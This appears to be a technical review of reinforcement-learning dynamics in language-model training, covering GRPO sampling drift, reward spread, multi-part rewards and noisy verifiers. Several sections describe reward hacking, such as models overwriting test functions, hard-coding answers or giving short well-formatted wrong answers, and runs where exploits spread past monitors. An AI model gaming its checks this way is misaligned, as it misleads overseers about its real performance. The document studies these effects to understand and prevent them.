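*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies the genetic comparison to GRPO. Sampling a finite group of G outputs adds random fluctuations to the average path of training, even if every reward is correct. Their typical size is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G. The fluctuations disappear as the policy approaches certainty, because a group that contains only one kind of output has no sampling variation.

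With a plain softmax gradient, the variance of random drift falls much more steeply near certainty than in the Wright–Fisher model. If two outputs are equally rewarded and the baseline is fixed, the variance of the logit's random change is proportional to x(1 − x)/G. Converting a change in the logit into a change in probability multiplies it by x(1 − x), so the variance of the change in probability is proportional to [x(1 − x)]³/G. Between x = 50% and x = 1%, the Wright–Fisher variance falls by a factor of 25, while the softmax variance falls by a factor of about 16,000. A softmax policy that drifts near one end may therefore take a very long time to leave, although it does not become fixed there.

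The inward push also changes the odds. It arises because equal steps in the logit produce unequal steps in probability. From a probability of 90%, raising the logit by 1 gives 96.1% and lowering it by 1 gives 76.8%, which average only 86.4%. An exploit that starts at 20% has a 24% chance of reaching 80% before it falls to 1% in the Wright–Fisher model. In the softmax model, where the logit stays constant on average, the chance is 54%. The push favours whichever behaviour is rarer, so it helps a rare exploit survive.

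This seems to conflict with the lock-in that Chung and colleagues found, since Fabbricatore and Palyulin's equation also contains an inward push. But the equation's derivation assumes small steps, and a natural-gradient step is proportional to 1/π. Close to certainty, where lock-in occurs, the step that follows a rare sample is no longer small, so the approximation fails.

The group baseline also limits drift. A group whose outputs all earn the same reward produces no update, so equally rewarded solutions can drift only while some outputs still fail. With eight outputs per group, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 99% when half of all outputs fail, 34% when 5% fail and 8% when 1% fail. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions on a prompt would therefore change mostly while the policy is still learning the task, and after that it is largely fixed.

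### When equal rewards still favour the leader

When a group includes failures, equally rewarded behaviours may no longer be neutral. If a policy has a separate logit for each behaviour, the expected plain-gradient update to the logit of a behaviour with reward 1 is proportional to π(1 − V), where π is the behaviour's probability and V is the policy's average reward. A more common behaviour therefore receives a larger update than a rarer one with the same reward.

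For example, suppose 40% of outputs are honest solutions, 10% are exploits and 50% fail. The average reward is 0.5, so the honest logit rises by 0.20 times the learning rate and the exploit's by only 0.05, which extends the honest solution's lead. If the two shares were swapped, the exploit would extend its lead by the same amount. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the corresponding result for GRPO, which is that the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to the difference in their probabilities.

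Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the average path of GRPO, which has no sampling noise. If several behaviours are correct, the one with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability. A behaviour's share of the probability among correct behaviours grows only if it exceeds the sum of the squares of all their shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 38%, so only the first share grows.

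Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) conclude in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that GRPO preserves the ratios between correct answers on average, but sampling noise makes these ratios drift and gradually concentrates the policy on a few correct answers. The variance of this noise is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. By their account, STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions, lets whichever correct answer starts out most likely take over even without noise, while DPO, which learns directly from preferences between pairs of outputs, tends to equalise the probabilities of correct answers.

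The disagreement about GRPO comes from the choice of gradient. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model training as a natural-gradient flow, in which the log-ratio of two behaviours changes by the difference between their advantages. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so their ratio stays constant. Lochab and colleagues use the plain gradient, which also weights each advantage by the behaviour's probability. Rad and colleagues obtain both versions, and get the one that is neutral between correct answers when each update penalises moving away from the current policy. PPO-style methods are often described as approximations to the natural gradient, so practical training may lie between the two.

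All three analyses treat behaviours as separate arms on a single prompt. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and a trick such as replying "Thought process:" may earn reward on thousands of them. Updates on other prompts could therefore make an exploit more likely on a prompt where it is rare, an effect that a one-prompt model leaves out.

### Collapse onto one correct answer

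Lochab and colleagues tested how much chance determines which token wins in a small artificial task. They used GRPO to train a policy for 300 steps to choose among 20 tokens, three of which were correct. They ran five random seeds for each of three starting ratios of the correct tokens.

| Starting ratio of the correct tokens | Seeds won by each token |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 5, 0, 0 |
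| 4 : 2 : 1 | 5, 0, 0 |

The policy concentrated on one correct token in every run. When the correct tokens started with equal probabilities, sampling noise created a small imbalance and the average gradient then amplified it, so which token won was arbitrary. When one token started with even a modest lead, with conditional probabilities of 41%, 32% and 27%, it won every time. However, five seeds could easily miss an occasional run in which noise overturns the initial lead, particularly when that lead is modest.

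Concentration becomes hard to reverse once an answer is too rare to appear in the samples. One of the language-model experiments by Lochab and colleagues used eight outputs per prompt and two passes through the data, so an answer that stayed at 1% probability would have had about a 15% chance of appearing even once.

In those experiments, they compared GRPO with their own method, UCPO, which adds a penalty that pulls the accepted answers towards equal probabilities. They trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for one attempt per problem and for 64 attempts, of which only one needs to succeed.

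| Model | GRPO, 1 attempt | UCPO, 1 attempt | GRPO, 64 attempts | UCPO, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% | 39.71% | 74.81% | 78.27% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% | 47.62% | 79.69% | 83.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% | 33.94% | 68.37% | 73.19% |

Every model trained with UCPO solved more problems in 64 attempts, with little or no loss in single-attempt accuracy. Correct solutions also varied more. The average share of mathematical expressions that were unique to one solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215. This supports the view that GRPO concentrates on fewer correct approaches than necessary. These results don't show whether the remaining approaches survived by chance or because they were more probable under the model from the start. Clipping can also narrow a policy's outputs.

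The small experiment suggests that initial preference usually decides which approach wins. A pretrained model rarely gives two approaches exactly equal probability, so the more common one should usually win whatever the seed. The same would apply to an exploit that the checker always accepts. Such an exploit would be most dangerous when the pretrained model already produces it more often than correct solutions, as might happen on hard problems. UCPO would not remove it, because UCPO's target gives equal probability to every accepted output, including the wrong ones.

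### Differences between seeds in reward hacking

If chance often decided between exploits and honest solutions, repeated runs of the same experiment should end differently. *Steering RL Training* provides a small test, using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems for 200 updates, with three random seeds per setup. The environment had a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that tested its code. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers.

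Without any countermeasure, the model learned the exploit in every run, after roughly 80 to 100 updates. Discovery didn't depend on luck despite the low starting rate, because each update used 256 answers, so 80 updates would include about 18 attempts even if the rate never rose. The exploit spread through selection rather than neutral drift, because most of the competing answers were failures, which earned much less than a successful exploit. The multiplication experiment in the previous section supports this, since the exploit spread in all ten runs with an exact gradient.

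Luck would matter more for a rarer exploit. If the initial rate were 100 times lower, 80 updates would have about a 17% chance of including at least one attempt. Increasing the batch tenfold would raise that chance to 84%. A larger batch makes each update less noisy, but it also gives the policy more opportunities to find a rare exploit, so over a fixed number of updates it could make exploitation more likely.

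Seeds made a visible difference once the experimenters tried to suppress the exploit. They used monitors to identify hacked answers, then either penalised those answers or removed them from the update. In most runs, the exploit ended up either fully suppressed or present in 40–60% of answers. Two of three runs learned the exploit when the monitor was a language model and flagged answers were removed. One of three learned it when flagged answers were penalised and the monitor was right 90% of the time.

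In that one run, an exploit that the monitor caught earned 0.5, the same as most failed answers, and one that it missed earned 3.5. Exploits therefore averaged 0.8, which was still better than failing. All three runs had this incentive, but the policy learned the exploit within 200 updates in only one of them, after the monitor missed a few early attempts. The proxy reward pushed training toward the exploit, but chance seems to have determined whether the policy learned it in that time.

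Removing flagged answers may also have increased the role of chance. In one run, the monitor eventually rejected more than half of the answers, which left a much smaller effective batch. The few exploits it missed then made up a large part of each update, and the behaviour spread within a few steps. Filtering also changed the mix of answers, so the run does not isolate the effect of a smaller batch.

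Three seeds are too few to estimate how often any of this happens. One hacked run in three is compatible with an underlying rate from about 1% to 91%, and even three in three is compatible with a rate as low as 29%. A new seed may also change the order of the problems and the starting weights of the trained adapter, so differences between runs do not measure gradient noise alone.

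## Reward spread: why training learns the easily separated behaviour first

Chance has the most influence when competing behaviours earn similar rewards. When their rewards differ, even the exact gradient favours one over the other, and how fast the policy changes depends on the reward spread on each prompt. This spread is signal, because a policy can learn to prefer some outputs only if their rewards differ. It also affects which behaviour the policy learns first, so training can favour a shortcut even without gradient noise.

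### No spread, no gradient

Suppose every output the policy is likely to produce earns the same reward c. With c as the baseline, these outputs have zero advantage, and any others are too rare to contribute much. The expected gradient is then close to zero, whether c is the best possible reward or the worst.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise. With the average reward as the baseline,

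|∇J|² ≤ (reward spread) × (mean of |∇ log π|²).

In the two-output example at even odds, both factors are 0.25 and the exact gradient is 0.25, so the two sides are equal.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of this kind. The expected gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times σ^(2/3), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, so a prompt with low spread gives a small gradient. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem, because its gradient usually stays large while the model still gives the right output a low probability. Three of the seven text-generation datasets examined contained many prompts with low spread and poor rewards. The Adam optimiser didn't help, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and low-spread prompts still contribute almost nothing to it. A short supervised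 phase before reinforcement learning did help, and on some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

When the reward spread is low, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives also vanish. Razin and colleagues show this in their later work on reward models. They also prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average spread to the power −1/3, so reducing the spread by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. The actual delay can be much longer, since the gradient in the two-output example shrinks in proportion to the spread. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so the delay would remain even with an infinitely large batch. *MMR1* (2025) gives a bound in the other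 direction for plain REINFORCE, showing that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward spread.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, while spread depends on the gaps between them. A reward model can therefore be high on one and low on the other, as in this example with three possible outputs.

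| Output | Probability | True reward | Accurate proxy | Inaccurate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decent | 49.95% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Bad | 49.95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate proxy ranks all three pairs correctly, but its spread is only 0.001 because it barely separates the two common outputs. The inaccurate proxy ranks only one pair correctly and has a spread of 0.25. If each output has its own logit, the true reward initially rises about 100 times faster with the inaccurate proxy. It then levels off at 0.9 because that proxy never favours the excellent output. The accurate proxy would eventually lead the policy to the excellent output.

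Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in true reward, while training with some almost completely inaccurate one achieves it quickly. The inaccurate model in their proof works because the output it rewards far more than any other is in fact good.

The theory was tested by training Pythia-2.8B to follow instructions, with a stronger reward model supplying the true reward. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of two kinds of comparisons, those between the policy's own outputs and those between outputs from an existing dataset, UltraFeedback. A sixth proxy kept the true ranking but shrank the gaps between rewards. All the rewards were on the same scale, so the differences in spread do not come from differences in units.

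| Reward used for training | Spread | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% own outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% own outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% own outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% own outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
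| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch (one pass through the prompts), spread had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.834 with the gain in true reward. A measure that averaged spread and accuracy had a correlation of 0.940 with the gain in true reward. The perfectly accurate proxy with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies. For the first couple of epochs, even training directly on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies.

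These correlations come from only a few reward functions, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low spread. The proxies' advantage was also temporary. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did when the policy was trained on the true reward directly, and it could fall as the policy began to exploit the proxy.

A second experiment used four publicly available reward models and several starting policies. One of the reward models, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest spread for every policy and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but no matching gain in true reward, because it was inaccurate. High spread speeds up training towards whatever behaviour the proxy scores highly.

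### Format before correctness

The same effect can occur within a single reward. Suppose a reply earns 1 point for the right format and 1 point for a correct answer. The policy has a separate logit for each, and the two outcomes are independent. Initially, it gets the format right 50% of the time and the answer right 3% of the time.

The format reward has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the correctness reward has a variance of 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. As in the two-output example, the exact gradient for each logit equals the variance of its reward, so the format logit initially moves about 8.6 times as fast. Converting a logit change into a probability change multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, so the format success rate initially rises about 74 times as fast in percentage points.

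With a learning rate of 0.1 and exact gradients, the policy develops as follows.

| Updates | Right format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 133 | 90% | 4.8% |
| 393 | 97% | 50% |
| 1,082 | 99% | 98% |

If the run stopped after 133 updates, the policy would appear to have learned only to format its answers. The two points are equally valuable and both rewards are accurate, so the starting success rates alone determine the order of learning. Neither part interferes with the other here, and the policy eventually learns both.

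Sampling makes correctness, the slower part, harder to learn. With the average reward as the baseline, the gradient noise scale is about 0.12 for the format logit and 39 for the correctness logit. A handful of outputs is enough to estimate the gradient direction reliably for format, while correctness needs dozens. About a fifth of the noise in the correctness gradient comes from variation in the format reward. A larger batch would reduce this noise but would not change the 8.6-to-1 ratio between the exact gradients.

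Adding an easy reward can therefore keep training going without the model learning the harder skill. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, proves that a reward with several parts keeps a positive spread as long as one part varies and is uncorrelated with the others. Its starting policy made format errors 28% of the time, which provided this variation. In the example above, a group of eight outputs has a 78% chance of containing no correct answer. The format reward still separates the outputs in more than 99% of groups, but in most of them the model learns only format.

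### When the parts of a reward compete

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each part of a reward influences a GRPO update. If the parts are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a part and the advantage is the part's standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the format example, the correlation is 0.95 for format and 0.32 for correctness.

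In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to translate English into Chinese, with one score for translation accuracy and another for readability. The policy learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese, and the share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after it. The share was only 5.6% when each score was divided by its own standard deviation before the two were added. It was lower still, at 1.2%, when ordinary GRPO was used with a large penalty for non-Chinese text. The imbalance in variance thus made the exploit dominant, but the exploit existed because text in the wrong language could still score well on readability.

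Larger groups should give less noisy gradients, although they also give the policy more outputs to learn from. In English–Japanese translation, they did not protect the policy. Increasing the group size from two to six raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered its translation score from 0.67 to 0.64. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a bandit with three rewards, but that test is less relevant here because the rewards differ mainly in random noise, not in how well they separate the arms.

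Competition between parts of the reward can also reduce a skill that the policy already has. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a reward for mathematical training that weighted accuracy, format and length equally. Between updates 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the policy had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. By the end of training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH benchmark had fallen from 86.4% to 72.0%, while its format score had risen from 47.6% to 96.6%.

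Low spread alone cannot explain that fall, because at an accuracy of 0.258 the accuracy reward still had a variance of about 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25. The parts of the reward also conflicted, since a short reply could earn the format and length points but left less room for reasoning. Replies that earned one of those two points tended to earn the other. If half of all replies earned both and the rest neither, the combined variance of the two points would be 1, about five times that of accuracy.

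Once accuracy has fallen, recovery becomes harder. If all problems were equally difficult, the share of eight-output groups with no correct answer would rise from 9% at an accuracy of 0.258 to 47% at 0.090. *COPO* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the policy shifts toward optimising format, rewards within each group become similar, and the learning signal weakens. Ackermann and colleagues' smaller model also shifted toward format.

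Models sometimes learn correctness before format. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Correctness rose first and levelled off after 25 to 30 updates, while format stayed near zero until then. The wider range allowed correctness a much larger spread, and the format reward could vary little while almost every reply failed it. The order therefore seems to depend on how strongly each reward separates the current outputs, not on whether it rewards something superficial.

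*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of task and shows that a model can fail to learn a part of the reward with low spread. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format, scoring an average of 0% on it over five runs, although its correctness reward rose normally. With the division, it scored 76% on format.

### Changing what the policy learns first

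The obvious remedy is to give the easy part less weight, but the reduction may have to be large. In the format example, the format reward would need a weight of about 0.12 for the two logits to start moving at the same speed. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 updates, while its correctness score dipped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often replies exceeded the limit, and a clear change appeared only at 0.25.

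Other methods change the weights automatically or make one reward depend on the other. We can calculate their initial effect in the format example from the success rates.

| Treatment of the two rewards | Speed of the format logit relative to correctness |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 8.6 |
| Each reward divided by its standard deviation | 2.9 |
| Weights proportional to standard deviation divided by mean | 1.5 |
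| Format point paid only for correct answers | 0.17 |

*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* use the second treatment, which narrows the gap but does not close it. *SAW* uses the third. The fourth reverses the order, because format earns nothing in the 97% of replies with wrong answers, while a correct answer now also earns the format point half the time. Liu and colleagues tested this with the length reward. With their own method, accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of replies over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

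Researchers disagree about whether to give high-variance parts of the reward more weight or less. *DVAO* (2026) gives them more because they carry a stronger learning signal. In the format example, that would increase format's initial lead. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) instead reduces the weight of parts whose average is already near the maximum. Yuan and colleagues raise the weight of parts that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With their method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 86.6% on MATH, compared with 72.0% under fixed equal weights. High variance helps find where the policy can learn quickly, but it doesn't identify which behaviour the designer wants.

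### When high spread favours a shortcut

High spread favours a shortcut when the policy already uses it in some outputs but not others, and almost always fails at the intended skill. This advantage shrinks as the policy comes to use the shortcut in nearly every output. In the format example, where 3% of answers are correct, the variance of the format reward falls below that of the correctness reward once the format is right more than 97% of the time. However, if the policy always uses an exploit that earns full reward on every prompt, all outputs score the same. The gradient then vanishes, and nothing in the reward pushes the policy back towards honest solutions.

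A shortcut that never appears in a model's outputs adds no spread to their rewards. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could either solve or pass by altering the problem or its test. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, cheating peaked at 80–90% of answers in two of these models, although Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. In another test, with three small models and 2,000 examples each, cheating generally took hold earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples contained cheating than when 5% did.

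The initial hacking rate is still a poor predictor of when an exploit will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer before half its answers were hacks. In one environment, a solution only had to pass the visible example tests. Ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass them were initially more common than programs with hard-coded answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated. In the paper's simulator, hard-coding on some problems also made hacking more likely on others.

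Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other problem orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks the policy has already found.

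## Random reward noise: does it attract or repel a learner?

Random reward noise left the average update unchanged in the two-output example, where it affected both outputs equally. It could matter more if one behaviour's reward were noisier than another's. Suppose an LLM judge always gives one kind of reply a 3 out of 5, and gives another kind a 1 or a 5 with equal probability. Both average 3, but a learning algorithm may still come to prefer one of them.

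### Algorithms that store an average for each action

In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) study how reward noise affects ε-greedy, a simple bandit algorithm that records the average reward of each action. It chooses the action with the highest recorded average with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an action at random. They prove that when actions have equal expected rewards, the probability that the algorithm chooses the one with less noisy rewards approaches one.

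The proof requires that one of the best actions has a fixed reward and that the others have symmetric, continuous reward distributions. It also requires ε to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that exploration never stops. In simulations where every action was noisy, the algorithm still chose the less noisy ones more often, though not exclusively. It also avoided a noisy action for a long time when that action was slightly better, with rewards between −1 and 1.2 compared with a fixed reward of 0.

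The bias arises because the algorithm corrects overestimates faster than underestimates. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0 and action B gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. If B's early rewards happen to average above 0, the algorithm keeps choosing B, and new rewards soon bring the average down. If they average below 0, the algorithm tries B only when it explores, so the error can last a long time.

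Organisation researchers described the same bias earlier. Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot-stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and offered it as an explanation of risk aversion that doesn't rely on people's traits. The name refers to a cat that, once burned, never jumps on a stove again, even a cold one, as Fujikawa recounts in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner only samples the disliked option less, rather than avoiding it entirely, and that most Bayesian learners also underestimate an option's value.

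Haupt and Narayanan treat the running total of B's rewards as a random walk. With ε fixed at 0.1, the total moves in 95% of rounds when it is above zero and 5% when it is below. If the steps are small, the chance that it is on a given side is inversely proportional to the square root of how often it moves there. B's average is therefore ahead only about 19% of the time, and about 7% of the time with ε at 0.01.

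They propose two corrections. The first divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose the action. The walk then has the same variance on both sides, so B is ahead half the time. Dividing by the probability itself would make the reward estimates unbiased, but it overcorrects, putting B ahead about 81% of the time in this example. The unbiased version is also risk-seeking in the paper's simulations. The square-root correction needs plenty of exploration and works only for two actions.

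The second correction adds a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to an action's average, where t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the action. The bonus grows until the algorithm chooses the action again. This restores neutrality between any number of equally good actions if ρ is large enough.

### A softmax policy can have the opposite bias

A policy gradient doesn't store a separate average for each action, so an unlucky reward affects it differently. Let x be the probability of action 1, s₁ and s₂ the reward variances of the two actions, and α the learning rate. With the baseline at the common mean, every advantage is pure noise. Sampling action 1 moves the logit by α(1 − x) times the noise, and sampling action 2 moves it by −αx times the noise. The average movement is zero, and its variance is

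α²x(1 − x)[(1 − x)s₁ + xs₂].

If s₁ = 9 and s₂ = 1, this variance is 0.738α² at x = 0.1 and 0.162α² at x = 0.9, so it is about 4.6 times as large when the policy mostly chooses the quiet action. The policy samples the noisy action less often at x = 0.1, but each sample moves the logit by 0.9 times a large error, compared with 0.1 times the error at x = 0.9.

A random walk spends more time where it moves slowly. An ε-greedy learner moves slowly when the less noisy action is ahead, while a softmax learner does so when the noisier action is ahead. Fabbricatore and Palyulin's drift-diffusion equation contains the same expression in square brackets. Solving it for these variances gives a policy that favours the noisier action 73% of the time, although the equation assumes natural-gradient updates and small steps.

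The bias is much weaker for the plain gradient. The average logit movement is zero, so a policy that starts at even odds and takes small steps is equally likely to reach 90% for either action first. The noise changes only how long the policy stays there. The policy also cannot end up on the noisy side with near certainty, because the average logit across many runs must stay at zero. If more runs are on the noisy side, those on the quiet side must be further from even odds on average.

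A small difference in average reward would also outweigh the effect. At x = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the inward push described earlier slightly raises the average probability of the noisy action. If the quiet action's average reward were about 0.03 higher than the noisy action's, that would cancel the push, even though the noisy action's reward has a standard deviation of 3. With a batch of 64 outputs, a difference of 0.0005 would be enough.

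The calculation doesn't apply to pass/fail rewards. A reward that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q), so two outputs with the same pass rate are equally noisy. The effect occurs only with graded scores, such as those from a judge that rates replies from 1 to 5.

The closest published experiments don't test this prediction directly. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents to choose between a certain and a risky arm. The agent meant to be risk-neutral was slightly risk-averse, which the paper attributes to noisy exploration. But the agents used R2D2, which learns value estimates, so the result is closer to the hot-stove effect. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) used a softmax policy on three arms with average rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and the same noise on each. When the policy chose one arm almost every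 time, the paper's modified estimator turned the reward noise into a random walk that could move the policy away from that arm. Fabbricatore and Palyulin also gave both arms equal noise in their simulations.

### Randomly flipped verdicts

With pass/fail rewards, random noise takes the form of wrong verdicts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If p is the probability that the policy gives an incorrect answer and η is the learning rate, Rad and colleagues derive the average change in p under GRPO as

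−η × (TPR − FPR) × p²(1 − p)² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. The difference TPR − FPR appears because it is the gap between the average rewards of correct and incorrect answers.

The sign of this gap determines the direction of learning. If the checker accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, p falls towards zero. If the two rates are equal, the reward gives no direction and the policy only drifts. If the checker accepts incorrect answers more often, training makes the policy worse. As long as the gap is positive and there is no KL penalty, the equation predicts that noise slows training without changing where it ends. With a KL penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a noisier checker leaves it permanently closer to the reference model.

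Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty. They flipped each output's verdict independently, at a chosen rate for each type of error. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs. The model solved about 12.8% of these problems before training.

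| TPR − FPR | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up with the clean one. The collapse in the last row is larger than a gap of −0.1 should cause, since a gap ten times as large in the other direction produced a gain of only eight points. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policies may have written longer replies, which receive zero reward when they exceed the length limit and so add more false negatives.

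False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same gap of 0.3. Rad and colleagues link this to a result about late training, but that result predicts faster convergence without false negatives, and the setting without them did worse. The division by σ explains the difference better. If every problem had the initial accuracy of 12.8%, σ would be 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so the policy would initially learn 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. But the equation assumes large groups. With groups of eight, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because 73% of groups with the false negatives would contain no rewarded output.

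### How many flipped verdicts training can tolerate

The best-known figure for how much reward noise a learner can tolerate comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random 40% of questions. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversed rewards. When they reversed the rewards on 50% of questions, training failed.

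Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found less tolerance for noise in coding. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 Python problems and reversed all the test results in some groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the score without reversals. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These differences are uncertain because the validation set had only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

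Training can tolerate many flipped rewards because their effects partly cancel. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of its GRPO advantages without changing their size. If this happens with probability f, the average update shrinks to 1 − 2f times its original size, which is 0.6 at f = 20% and 0.2 at f = 40%. When sampling noise already dominates each update, as the batch-size measurements suggested, the gradient noise scale grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f)², which is about 2.8 at f = 20% and 25 at f = 40%.

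By this calculation, learning at 40% should be about five times slower, so Lv and colleagues' result looks surprisingly good. Much of the improvement may have required little information about whether answers were correct. When they rewarded phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked the answer, the same model reached 70.2%, although its performance later declined. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains mostly did not carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models. The 40% result may therefore reflect what Qwen models had already learned more than how much noise reinforcement learning can withstand.

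Tolerance for reward errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single outputs. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single outputs would only slow convergence, but Plesner and colleagues found that it did more harm. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with 10% of outputs flipped, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped, and 0.900 without flips. These comparisons use only a few runs.

GRPO's normalisation could explain the difference. If all eight outputs in a group are correct, flipping the whole group's rewards still leaves them equal and produces no update. If each output's reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of such groups contain at least one flip. When exactly one reward is flipped, that output gets an advantage of about −2.65, and the update makes a correct answer less likely. This happens more often as the policy improves, because more groups are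 entirely correct. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards within each group, so the same problem may not arise there.

| Study | Model and task | Random errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 3.8 points below clean training |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions | Collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, coding | 30% of groups | About 2 points below |
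| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, coding | 10% of outputs | 3.6 points below, by best score |
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 2.2 points below |

The Llama collapse that Gupta and Joshi highlight conflicts with the simple theory, under which 30% flips leave a gap of 0.4 and should only slow learning. In a study by El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, independent flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a fixed training length, a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about six points in a short test. These results don't support a single safe error rate for training.

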